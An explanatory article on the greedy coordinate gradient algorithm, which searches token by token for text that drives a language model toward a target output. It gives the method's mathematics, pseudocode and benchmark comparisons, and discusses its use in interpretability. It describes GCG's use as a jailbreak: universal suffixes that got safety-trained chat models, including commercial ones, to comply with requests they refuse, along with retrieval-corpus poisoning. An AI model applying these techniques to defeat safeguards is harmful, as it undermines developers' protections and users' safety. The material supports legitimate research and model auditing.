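# Greedy coordinate gradient: searching for text inputs with gradients, and its use in interpreting language models

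## Text as something to optimise: tokens, losses and gradients

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an algorithm that searches for text that makes a language model produce a chosen result. The user expresses that result as a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to it, and the algorithm changes the text one unit at a time to lower the loss. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as an attack on chat models trained to refuse certain requests. Other researchers have since used similar searches to find text that activates a particular component of a model, to look for hidden triggers and to measure memorisation. All of these uses depend on how a language model turns text into numbers, because a gradient exists only for numbers that can vary smoothly.

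### From tokens to probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or parts of words. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a row in its embedding matrix, $W_E$. This row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives representative sizes of about 50,000 tokens for the vocabulary and about 768 numbers for each embedding.

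Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two blocks. An attention block carries information to each position from that position and earlier ones, and a feedforward block then works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The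 computation from tokens to next-token probabilities is called a forward pass.

The probability of a longer continuation is a product. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of a target continuation, the model gives the target the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_H \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{H-1}),$$

and Zou and colleagues take as their loss the negative logarithm of that probability:

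$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the target is "blue skies", treated as two tokens. The current prompt gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and, once "blue" is in place, gives "skies" a probability of 0.1. The product is 0.05 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 3.0. A better prompt that raises the product to 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. Training a language model lowers a loss of the same form by adjusting the model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes.

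### Why small steps work for images and fail for text

After a forward pass produces a loss, a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss through the layers to the input. This gives the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each input number rose slightly. The gradient is nearly all one needs to optimise an image. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, starts from random noise and uses derivatives to adjust the image gradually until a chosen neuron responds strongly. This works because changing a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 still leaves an image, and the next step can start from there.

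Tokens are discrete, so a token can't be changed by a small amount. Token 4,021 might be "river" and token 4,022 a fragment of a surname, with nothing between them. Embeddings are continuous, so a program can move one a short way along the gradient, but the new vector generally won't match any row of the embedding matrix and won't correspond to any text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, when reviewing earlier attempts, that replacing the vector with the nearest real token can lose what the optimisation gained.

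Trying every prompt is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens, or roughly $10^{90}$. Testing a billion per second would take more than $10^{73}$ years. Far fewer prompts differ from a given one in a single token, 20 × 31,999 = 639,980, but testing each one exactly takes its own forward pass, and a search has to take many steps. There are about 195 billion ways to replace two tokens at once. A search therefore needs a way to identify, with little computation, which of the 639,980 single replacements are worth testing.

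### The one-hot identity

The cheap way comes from rewriting the embedding lookup. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary and holds a one at the current token and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix picks out one row and cancels all the others, so for token number $i$ with one-hot vector $e_i$,

$$e_i W_E = \text{row } i \text{ of } W_E.$$

A vocabulary might have three tokens, "tea", "rain" and "chair", with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1). The one-hot vector for "rain" is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives (0, 2), the same vector that a lookup returns. But only the multiplication has a derivative, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) note in *ADAPT*. Using it doesn't require changing the model. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025), for instance, writes the input of an ordinary transformer as a matrix of one-hot vectors.

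Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at that position is $W_E\, g$. Its entry for each token in the vocabulary is the dot product of that token's embedding with $g$. Tokens absent from the prompt also get entries, because the gradient includes the loss's slope with respect to every component of the one-hot vector, including the zeros. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, a single backward pass therefore gives 640,000 slopes.

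Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ means lowering one entry of the one-hot vector from one to zero and raising another from zero to one. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two embeddings, the gradient estimate of the resulting change in loss is

$$(w_b - w_a) \cdot g.$$

Suppose the current token in the toy vocabulary is "tea" and $g$ is (0.5, −1). The three entries are 0.5 for "tea", −2 for "rain" and 0.5 for "chair". By this estimate, replacing "tea" with "rain" would lower the loss by 2.5, and replacing it with "chair" would leave the loss unchanged.

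The prediction is only first-order. It extends the slope at the current token in a straight line to another token, but the real loss may curve considerably over that distance. Finding the true loss requires running a forward pass on a candidate, which is a copy of the prompt with the replacement in it.

The gradient estimate still saves a lot of computation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the estimate for attacks on text classifiers, ranks every possible replacement using one forward and one backward pass, whereas a naive search would query the classifier separately for each. The dot products add little computation. According to *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), they take as many multiplications as the model's own output step.

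A backward pass requires the model's weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this the white-box setting, in which the person running the search has complete knowledge of the model. Black-box methods work without access to the model's internals, for example by asking another language model to suggest rewrites. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and finds that black-box prompting can succeed when the trigger can be inferred from the context alone, but does not find the changes that activate a component most. In practice, GCG is therefore used on models with public weights, or by developers on their own models.

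### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Text that a search has optimised for one loss alone tends to come out as gibberish, and researchers want to know how far it has strayed from ordinary language. They usually ask a language model. The cross-entropy of a text is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the same definition:

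$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big).$$

Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B, an open language model, to measure the cross-entropy of 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The mean was 3.7 and the standard deviation was 1.1. An excerpt one standard deviation above the mean therefore has a cross-entropy of 4.8, which corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{4.8}$, or about 121. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing evenly among 121 tokens.

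A perplexity near 100 is unremarkable for a 12-token prompt, because the model has almost no context for its predictions. Published figures can be much lower. Hugging Face reports 16.44 for the large version of GPT-2 on a standard set of Wikipedia text when each prediction can draw on at least 512 earlier tokens, and 19.44 when the evaluation cuts the same text into separate blocks. The difference between the two figures comes from the context alone. Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, so comparisons between models with different vocabularies are unreliable.

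Cross-entropy is a reasonably good proxy for fluency. Graham and colleagues collected human ratings for a subset of their optimised texts and found that they had a correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. But the texts with the lowest cross-entropy often repeat one word, which makes them easy to predict. They therefore accept only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they matched to human writing. The upper limit is generous. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100 and would lie almost five standard deviations from the mean of the Pythia measurements above, although those come from a different model and a fixed length of text.

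### What the loss can measure

The one-hot identity applies to any quantity that the model computes from the one-hot input through differentiable operations. The loss can therefore depend on one of the many such quantities inside a transformer rather than on the model's output. Researchers call the quantity they choose a feature.

One common choice is a neuron. The feedforward block multiplies the residual vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the outputs of that function. Because the function acts on each number separately, a neuron may mean something by itself. The coordinates of the residual stream lack this advantage because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that interacts with it would not change the model's behaviour, so no coordinate is more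 natural than another. Researchers who study the residual stream choose a direction in it, a vector $v$, and measure how far the activations point that way with the dot product $r \cdot v$, where $r$ is the residual vector at some position.

Neurons have a drawback as objects of study, which is that many respond to several unrelated things. A widely held explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions and so have to store them along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to pull these apart. It takes an activation vector $r$, computes a long list of values $f(r)$, and reconstructs the vector from them:

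$$\hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(W_{\text{enc}}\, r + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A penalty during training keeps most values in the list inactive for any given input. Each entry is an SAE latent, and ideally stands for a single recognisable concept, such as text in French. Graham and colleagues prefer latents to neurons as targets because latents are more precise, though how well a given latent fits its concept has to be tested.

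To search for text that maximises a feature $f$, we set $L(x) = -f(x)$ and minimise as before. The search has different uses depending on what $f$ measures. If $f$ is the probability of an output, an attacker can use the search to get round a model's safeguards, and a developer can use it to audit the model before release for inputs that trigger unwanted behaviour. If $f$ is an internal activation, the resulting text is evidence about what that component responds to, so the search can help interpret the model. Thompson and colleagues use the term "dreaming" for constructing inputs that strongly activate a chosen feature. In their view, it differs from an attack mainly because it targets the model's internals rather than its outputs.

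The loss uses the probability of a target fixed in advance, rather than the model's actual reply, because drawing a token from the output probabilities is a discrete choice and no gradient passes through it. The target is a proxy, so a search can make it more likely in ways that nobody intended. In one task from Graham and colleagues, economists judged a politician's healthcare plan to be either "rash" or "sound", and the goal was to edit an earlier sentence so that "rash" became the more likely word. The search filled the sentence with disjointed words about fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

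### From HotFlip to model internals

The method's components were developed over about six years, in work that alternated between attacking models and examining them. HotFlip appeared in December 2017 and at a conference in 2018. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to attack a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. They chose character changes by the gradient estimate and made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles, even counting only high-confidence errors. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) presented HotFlip as a link between adversarial examples and explanation, because the gradients that guide an attack also indicate which parts of an input matter to a prediction.

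In 2020, Shin and colleagues introduced AutoPrompt, which searched for whole tokens to find out what fill-in-the-blank language models had learned, without training them further. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with a prompt found by AutoPrompt, compared with 85.2% with one the researchers wrote by hand. In 2023, Zou and colleagues described GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. At each step, GCG considers replacements at every position, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance.

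Within months, researchers returned to targeting model internals. In January 2024 Thompson and colleagues extended GCG to neurons and residual-stream directions in Pythia-12B and added a preference for fluent text. Cardoso and colleagues credit Shabalin and colleagues with applying that method to SAE latents later the same year, in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. In 2025 ContextBench introduced a benchmark covering both SAE latents and models with hidden triggers, and in 2026 ADAPT introduced a search designed specifically for latents.

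## How GCG chooses which token to replace

GCG starts from a prompt in which some positions are editable and replaces a single token at each step, typically for several hundred steps. Zou and colleagues based it on greedy coordinate descent, which would compute the exact loss of every possible single-token replacement and then make the best one. That would take hundreds of thousands of forward passes per step, so GCG approximates it by using the gradient to shortlist replacements for each position, then running forward passes to compute the exact loss for a random sample of them.

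### One iteration

Suppose we want 20 tokens that make a model reply "blue skies". The search can start from any text. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an open-source implementation of GCG, by default starts from the letter x repeated 20 times.

Each iteration runs a forward pass on the current prompt to compute the loss, and a backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each editable position. For each position, GCG shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries, because the gradient estimate predicts that these would lower the loss most. It then builds $B$ candidates, each by copying the current prompt, picking an editable position at random, and replacing the token there with one drawn at random from that position's shortlist. A forward pass on each candidate gives its exact loss, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the prompt for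 the next iteration.

In pseudocode, with $T$ as the number of iterations:

```
input: prompt x, editable positions I, loss L, numbers T, k and B

repeat T times:
    run x forward and backward to get the one-hot gradient
        at every position in I
    for each position i in I:
        S[i] = the k tokens with the most negative entries at i
    for b = 1 to B:
        c[b] = a copy of x
        draw a position i from I and a token v from S[i]
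        put v at position i of c[b]
    compute the exact loss L(c[b]) of every candidate
    x = the candidate with the lowest loss

return x
```

GCG makes all its random draws uniformly, so the token at the top of a shortlist is as likely to be drawn as the one at the bottom. It uses the gradient only to decide which tokens are eligible, then chooses among the sampled replacements by their exact losses.

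Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 256 and $B$ to 512, and ran 500 iterations on 20 editable tokens. A $k$ of 256 keeps 0.8% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. A smaller $k$ makes the search rely more on the gradient. If $k$ is 1, each position has only one possible replacement, so GCG can choose among just 20 candidates. The gradient has no effect if $k$ equals the size of the vocabulary, because every token is then eligible.

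The batch size $B$ controls how thoroughly GCG tests the shortlists. With $k$ at 256, the 20 positions offer 5,120 candidates. Because some draws repeat, 512 draws give about 487 different candidates, so each candidate has just under a 10% chance of being tested. A larger $B$ makes each iteration more likely to find a good replacement, but the computation increases in proportion. The number of iterations $T$ limits how many replacements the search can make. With $T$ at 500, the search can make an average of 25 replacements at each of the 20 positions, so later iterations mostly revise tokens that earlier ones inserted.

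In the pseudocode, GCG replaces the current prompt with the lowest-loss candidate, even if that candidate has a higher loss than the current prompt. This can take the search out of a local minimum, but it can also lose a good prompt, so Gray Swan AI's program records the loss at every step and returns the best string from the whole run. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which searches for tokens to append to a safety instruction, accepts a candidate only if it improves on the current loss. This rule prevents the measured loss from rising, but it also prevents the search from leaving a local minimum.

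Moving regardless of the current loss can also make the search return repeatedly to the same text, which is called a self-loop. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG on reward models, which score a chatbot's responses, to find short responses with very high or very low scores. The original algorithm was prone to self-loops on sequences of two to five tokens. A likely reason is that short sequences offer few candidates. Two positions with 256 replacements each give only 512, and 512 random draws would test about 63% of them. A search that leaves a good prompt will therefore often return to it on the next iteration.

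### Deriving the gradient estimate

The ranking of tokens comes from a Taylor expansion. Let $\ell(w)$ be the loss as a function of the embedding at one position, with all the other tokens fixed. The current token $a$ has embedding $w_a$, and a possible replacement $v$ has embedding $w_v$. Expanding the loss around $w_a$ gives

$$\ell(w_v) = \ell(w_a) + (w_v - w_a)\cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_v - w_a)^\top H\,(w_v - w_a) + \dots$$

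Here $g$ is the gradient at $w_a$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the embedding moves. The gradient estimate keeps the first-order term and drops the rest:

$$\ell(w_v) - \ell(w_a) \approx (w_v - w_a)\cdot g = w_v\cdot g - w_a\cdot g.$$

The products $w_v \cdot g$ are the entries of the one-hot gradient. Some descriptions of GCG, such as the one in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), use the gradient with respect to the embeddings instead, which gives the same shortlist.

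GCG ranks tokens by $w_v \cdot g$ and leaves out $w_a \cdot g$, the term for the current token. As *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out, this doesn't affect the ranking because $w_a \cdot g$ is the same for every replacement at a given position. For example, if $w_a \cdot g$ is −1.5, two tokens with $w_v \cdot g$ values of −2 and −1 have predicted changes of −0.5 and +0.5, which are in the same order.

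The current token's slope does matter when comparing replacements at different positions. Suppose that at position 3 the current token has a slope of −1.5 and the best replacement a slope of −2, while at position 8 the current token has a slope of 1 and the best replacement a slope of −1. Ranking by the replacement's slope alone would favour position 3, even though the predicted change in loss is −0.5 there and −2 at position 8. GCG avoids this problem because it makes a separate shortlist for each position, draws the position at random and compares candidates from different positions only by their exact losses.

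Because GCG drops the term, it doesn't check whether the predicted changes are negative. If fewer than $k$ tokens at a position have a lower slope than the current token, the shortlist will also contain the current token and others predicted to raise the loss. Testing these uses up forward passes, but GCG won't choose them as long as the sample also contains a better replacement.

### A worked example

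A small example shows why GCG needs the exact losses. Assume that there is one editable position, that embeddings have two coordinates, and that the loss is the squared distance from the embedding to the point (1, 1):

$$\ell(x, y) = (x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2.$$

The current token's embedding is (0, 0), so its loss is 2. The gradient is $(2(x-1),\, 2(y-1))$, which at (0, 0) equals (−2, −2). Four tokens could replace the current one. For "apple", with embedding (1, 0.8), the predicted change is $1 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times (-2) = -3.6$. The same calculation for the others gives:

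| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Exact loss | Actual change | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | (1, 0.8) | −3.6 | 0.04 | −1.96 | 1.64 |
| "bridge" | (3, 2) | −10 | 5 | +3 | 13 |
| "cloud" | (0.5, 0.5) | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| "door" | (−1, 0) | +2 | 5 | +3 | 1 |

The gradient ranks "bridge" first by a wide margin, but inserting it would raise the loss from 2 to 5. Its embedding lies in roughly the right direction from (0, 0) but far beyond the target. The straight-line prediction doesn't account for overshooting, so it puts the new loss at −8, which is impossible for a squared distance.

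The last column equals the second-order term. For this loss, $H$ has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_v - w_a)^\top H (w_v - w_a)$ is the squared length of the step from the old embedding to the new one. For "bridge" that is $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$, and for "apple" it is $1^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$. This loss is quadratic, so it has no higher-order terms. A real transformer's loss does, and its curvature differs by direction, so the estimate can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

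If $k$ is 3, the shortlist contains "bridge", "apple" and "cloud", and leaves out "door". Forward passes on all three would give losses of 5, 0.04 and 0.5, and GCG would choose "apple". If $k$ is 1, the only candidate is "bridge", and GCG would end up with a loss of 5. GCG can also miss "apple" through sampling. If $k$ is 3 but GCG makes only two random draws, there is a 4 in 9 chance that neither is "apple", in which case it would usually choose "cloud".

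The dot product depends on both how well a step aligns with the downhill direction and how long the step is, so it tends to favor long steps. In this example, "bridge" is the worst aligned of the three tokens on the shortlist, but it ranks first because its step is about five times as long as the step to "cloud", which lies exactly in the downhill direction. *TAO-Attack* identifies this as a weakness of GCG and proposes ranking by alignment first. The terms that the estimate neglects can grow larger over a long step, but how often the estimate misleads in real models has to be measured.

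### How HotFlip and AutoPrompt choose

HotFlip ranks replacements by the same estimate without checking them. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to make a classifier fail, so they looked for the largest predicted increase in loss rather than the largest decrease. Their formula has to keep the term for the current character because they searched over all positions at once. With the signs reversed, this method would insert "bridge" in the worked example.

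To change several characters, HotFlip uses beam search, which adds one change at a time and keeps only the best few sequences of changes. It computes a fresh gradient after each change and scores a sequence by adding up the predicted effects. With a beam of width $b$ and $r$ changes, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss of every possible change would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. In HotFlip's tests, greedy search was less effective than beam search, especially at causing high-confidence errors. HotFlip also generates altered texts as training data to make the classifier more robust. Speed matters most there, so it makes all the highest-ranked changes together after a single backward pass.

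Relying on the estimate was enough to fool a character-level classifier. Zou and colleagues suggest that much of the earlier work on attacking language models had aimed at simpler problems like this one. Making a chat model produce a particular sentence is harder, because the prompt has to make each token in the sentence likely in turn.

AutoPrompt added the exact test. Shin and colleagues choose one position in the prompt, use the gradient to find the $k$ most promising tokens for it, and run $k$ forward passes to see which works best. When they searched for prompts to classify film reviews, they tried $k = 10$ and $k = 100$. They also computed the gradient on one batch of examples and tested the replacements on another, which makes it less likely that a token is chosen because of quirks in a few reviews. If AutoPrompt tested the top three tokens in the worked example, it would choose "apple".

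GCG differs from AutoPrompt only when a prompt has several editable positions. Suppose the best replacement at position 1 would lower the loss by 0.1 and the best at position 7 would lower it by 0.8. An AutoPrompt step at position 1 can lower the loss by at most 0.1, however many tokens it tests there. GCG spreads its tests over all the positions. With 512 candidates and 20 positions, it runs only about 26 tests at position 7 and may miss the best token there, but it needs only one good replacement somewhere in the prompt.

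ARCA, a method published the same year as GCG, was designed to improve the estimate by computing gradients at several possible replacements as well as at the current token. Zou and colleagues thought combining this with GCG's search over all positions would probably work even better, but they kept to the simpler method.

### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with earlier optimisers by measuring how often each could find a prompt that made a model output an exact target string. The targets were the first 100 of a set of 500 strings that safety-trained models normally avoid producing. The strings in the full set were 3 to 44 tokens long, averaging 16. Each method ran for 500 steps and could edit 20 tokens, which made up the user's entire message. AutoPrompt used the same $k$ and $B$ as GCG. The other two methods, PEZ and GBDA, optimise continuous quantities and convert them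 to tokens. For these, the researchers ran 16 searches at once and kept the best result.

| Method | Exact match, Vicuna-7B | Loss, Vicuna-7B | Exact match, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

Both models are small and date from 2023, so these success rates don't show how current models would respond. The comparison is still useful for judging the search methods, because all four used the same models, strings, loss and number of editable tokens.

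The difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is the most informative because the two methods are otherwise so similar. The shared settings put AutoPrompt at some disadvantage. A shortlist of 256 tokens at a single position gives only 256 distinct candidates, so a batch of 512 must contain repeats. The size of the gap also depends on the task. When Zou and colleagues counted any compliant reply as a success instead of requiring an exact string, AutoPrompt reached 95% on Vicuna and GCG reached 99%. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt reached 45% and GCG 56%.

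*Claudini* (2026) later found a similar result when it tested how well each optimiser could make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Each optimiser could edit 15 tokens and had a fixed budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Random tokens have no meaning that a search could exploit and don't resemble the text that safety training targets. Averaged over five open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the loss was 4.43 for GCG, 9.24 for AutoPrompt, 11.0 for GBDA and 11.2 for PEZ. GCG had the lowest loss on every model. AutoPrompt's advantage over the two continuous methods, GBDA and PEZ, was less consistent, and PEZ clearly beat it on Gemma-2-2B.

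Continuous optimisation is not always worse. In the same experiment, a 2024 continuous method based on projected gradient descent had an average loss of 4.44, almost the same as GCG's. GCG's result also depends on its settings. *Claudini* reports that tuning them automatically lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26.

In the most recent comparison, *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) ran 14 optimisers with equal computation on four open models, including Gemma 4 from 2026, and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method, and PEZ and GBDA also did poorly. GCG had a mean rank of about 4.5 (1 is best), and two of its variants ranked higher. The ranking was similar on embedding models, which convert texts to vectors for search engines, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Testing replacements exactly therefore remains an advantage on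 newer models and on a different kind of task. It is less clear how much the gradient contributes, since one optimiser that replaced it with random numbers had a mean rank of about 5.

### One text for several prompts or models

A text that works with one prompt may fail with another. Someone might want a single phrase that, added to questions about cooking, trains and the weather, makes every answer begin with "Good morning". The search then minimises the sum of the losses,

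$$L_{\text{total}}(t) = L_1(t) + L_2(t) + \dots + L_m(t),$$

where $t$ is the shared phrase and $L_j$ is the loss when the phrase accompanies prompt $j$. Each prompt can have its own target.

To do this, GCG only has to add up the one-hot gradients from the different prompts when making the shortlists and add up the exact losses when choosing among the candidates. If one candidate has losses of 0.2 and 3.0 on two prompts and another has 1.2 and 1.3, GCG keeps the second because its total is lower (2.5 versus 3.2), even though the first is much better on one prompt.

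Zou and colleagues clip each prompt's gradient to unit length before adding the gradients together, so that a prompt with a very steep gradient cannot determine the shortlist alone. They do not scale the losses this way. They also found that starting with one prompt, and adding the next only when the current text worked on all the earlier ones, gave better results than optimising for all the prompts from the start.

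The sum can also include losses from several models, provided they share a tokeniser. Otherwise, the same entry in two models' gradients could refer to different tokens, and adding them would be meaningless. Their embeddings can differ, because the one-hot gradient has one entry per token whatever the length or values of the embeddings. Zou and colleagues note that methods which optimise the embeddings directly lack this advantage.

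Searches that summed the loss over several prompts and models found short strings that got safety-trained chat models to comply with many requests they would normally refuse. The strings also worked on some commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. Longer searches did not always work better on other models. In one run, the loss on the models used in the search kept falling, but the success rate on other models rose during the first half and then began to decline because the text had overfitted to the models that supplied the gradients.

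### Forward passes and other practical details

At the original settings, each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass to make the shortlists and 512 forward passes to test the candidates. A run of 500 iterations therefore takes 256,500 forward passes and 500 backward passes. A backward pass is usually estimated to take about as much computation as two forward passes, so making the shortlists accounts for less than 1% of the total.

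Testing the candidates takes most of the time, as Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, they measured an average of 4.1 seconds per iteration for Vicuna-7B and 8.9 seconds for Llama-2-7B-Chat when searching for exact strings. At that speed, 500 iterations take about 34 and 74 minutes. Using several prompts takes longer, because each candidate needs a forward pass for every prompt. With 25 prompts, each iteration needs 12,800 forward passes once all of them are in use.

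Implementations save some of this work by reusing computation that the candidates share. Later tokens don't affect the model's computation for earlier ones, so the computation for any text before the editable tokens is identical for all 512 candidates. Gray Swan AI's program does it once and stores the result, which saves the most work when a long conversation comes before the editable tokens. If the candidates don't all fit in memory, the program can also test them in smaller groups without changing the search's result.

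A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will output the target. A model that always outputs its most probable next token produces the target only if each target token ranks first at its turn. Suppose the target is again "blue skies". A prompt that gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and "skies" a probability of 0.4 has a loss of about 1.0, but the model will write something else after "blue" if another token has a probability of 0.5. A different prompt could give both target tokens a probability of 0.5 and produce the target, even though its loss is higher, at about 1.4. Gray Swan AI's program has an option to stop as soon as every target token ranks first.

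GCG works with token numbers, but people usually enter text, and converting tokens to text and back doesn't always give the same tokens. If the search puts "sun" next to "flower" and the vocabulary also has a token for "sunflower", the tokeniser may turn the text into one token instead of two. The model would then receive 19 tokens rather than 20, and the loss that the search computed would apply to a sequence that nobody can produce by typing.

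To prevent this, Gray Swan AI's program converts every candidate to text and back to tokens before testing it, and discards any candidate that changes. The program therefore tests fewer than $B$ candidates, but their losses remain valid when someone enters the text. By default, it also excludes tokens with characters outside the basic English character set.

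## How accurate the gradient estimate is and why the search gets stuck

GCG spends almost all of its computation on exact tests, but it only tests tokens that the gradient has shortlisted, so the quality of the shortlists limits what it can find. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) points out that a shortlist of one token would be enough if the gradient were perfectly accurate. Zhao and colleagues consider the gradient far from accurate. The effect on the search depends on how often and how badly the gradient misranks tokens.

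### What the ranking predicts

The most detailed measurements for language models come from Cardoso and colleagues, who tested whether a token's gradient rank predicts its effect on an SAE latent. They chose 50 latents from layers throughout Gemma 2 2B, ten from each of five levels of difficulty. They had run GCG on each latent from six starting prompts, and for each latent they re-examined the saved prompts from the best and worst runs.

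For each saved prompt, they generated 128 new candidates. Half came from GCG's usual procedure, with shortlists of 1,024 tokens. For the other half, they drew replacements from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at the position being replaced. Both halves started from the same prompts, so neither had a better starting point. They then recorded which candidates activated the latent more strongly than the saved prompt did, and where each successful token stood in the gradient ranking.

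Among the candidates shortlisted using the gradient, tokens at every rank were almost equally likely to give an improvement. But the highest-ranked tokens tended to give larger improvements, so they contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain.

When Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens produced more improvements, so the ranking does matter. The even distribution within the shortlist doesn't contradict this, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a shortlist of 1,024 holds only the top 0.4%. The gradient seems to work as a coarse filter that can pick out a promising part of the vocabulary but is a poor guide to the order within that part, apart from a few unusually good tokens at the top.

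Many of the improvements among the model-sampled candidates also had high gradient ranks, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom, so GCG would never have shortlisted them. The size of this cluster is hard to interpret, because a language model often proposes punctuation, and frequent proposals produce more successes even if each one is no more likely to help. The cluster does show that some useful tokens get very poor gradient estimates.

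In an earlier study of a different kind of model, the gradient ranked replacements more accurately. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, searched for passages that a retrieval model, the part of a search engine that matches texts to queries, would rate as relevant to many queries. When they compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with the true ranking, the gradient put the best token first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time. If the ranking covered these models' full vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a random order would put the best token in the top ten about 0.03% of the time.

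In both studies, the best replacements tend to be near the top of the gradient's ranking, but the top-ranked one is usually not the best. Retrieval models may be an easier case, since almost any token change alters a similarity score slightly, whereas an SAE latent is inactive on most text.

If the largest gains come from the tokens the gradient ranks highest, GCG's uniform draws are somewhat wasteful. With the original settings, the 20 positions have 200 top-ten tokens in total, and GCG would test only about 19 of them in an iteration. Su and colleagues instead tested the top five tokens at each of 30 positions. In 400 trials on one retrieval model, this set of 150 candidates contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for a set of 150 tokens from a single position.

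### Random replacements at equal cost

Removing the gradient and giving the search the same amount of computation tests more directly what the gradient contributes. Su and colleagues ran searches of 2,000 steps with 150 candidates per step, using either gradient-shortlisted tokens at one position or random replacements. The gradient adds only about 2% to the computation in each step, so the two searches used nearly equal amounts. They measured how often the finished passage appeared among the top 20 results for queries that the search had not used.

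The gradient-guided search had a higher average than random replacement for all five retrieval models on both datasets, but the margin varied widely. With questions from Natural Questions, one of the datasets, the gradient-guided search reached 66% of queries on a model named ANCE, compared with 31% for random replacement. The figures were 2.0% and 1.7% on the most resistant model, and 91% and 80% on the easiest.

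For language models, the closest comparison is in the benchmark by Ben-Tov and Sharif. It includes RAL, a version of the GCG variant PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient. RAL ranked close to GCG and about two places below PAL. Only differences above 1.48 ranks were statistically significant, so RAL was significantly worse than PAL but did not differ significantly from GCG.

Neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of the gradient, because the methods also test different numbers of candidates per step. RAL tests 32, PAL 128 and GCG 512, so with equal computation RAL takes many more steps than GCG. To see why this matters, suppose that 1% of all possible replacements would improve the current prompt. A step with 32 random candidates has a 27.5% chance of including at least one of them, and a step with 512 has a 99.4% chance. But 16 small steps take the same computation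 as one large step, and they would make about four improvements in total if the 1% stayed constant. The large step makes only one improvement, although it can choose the best of about five.

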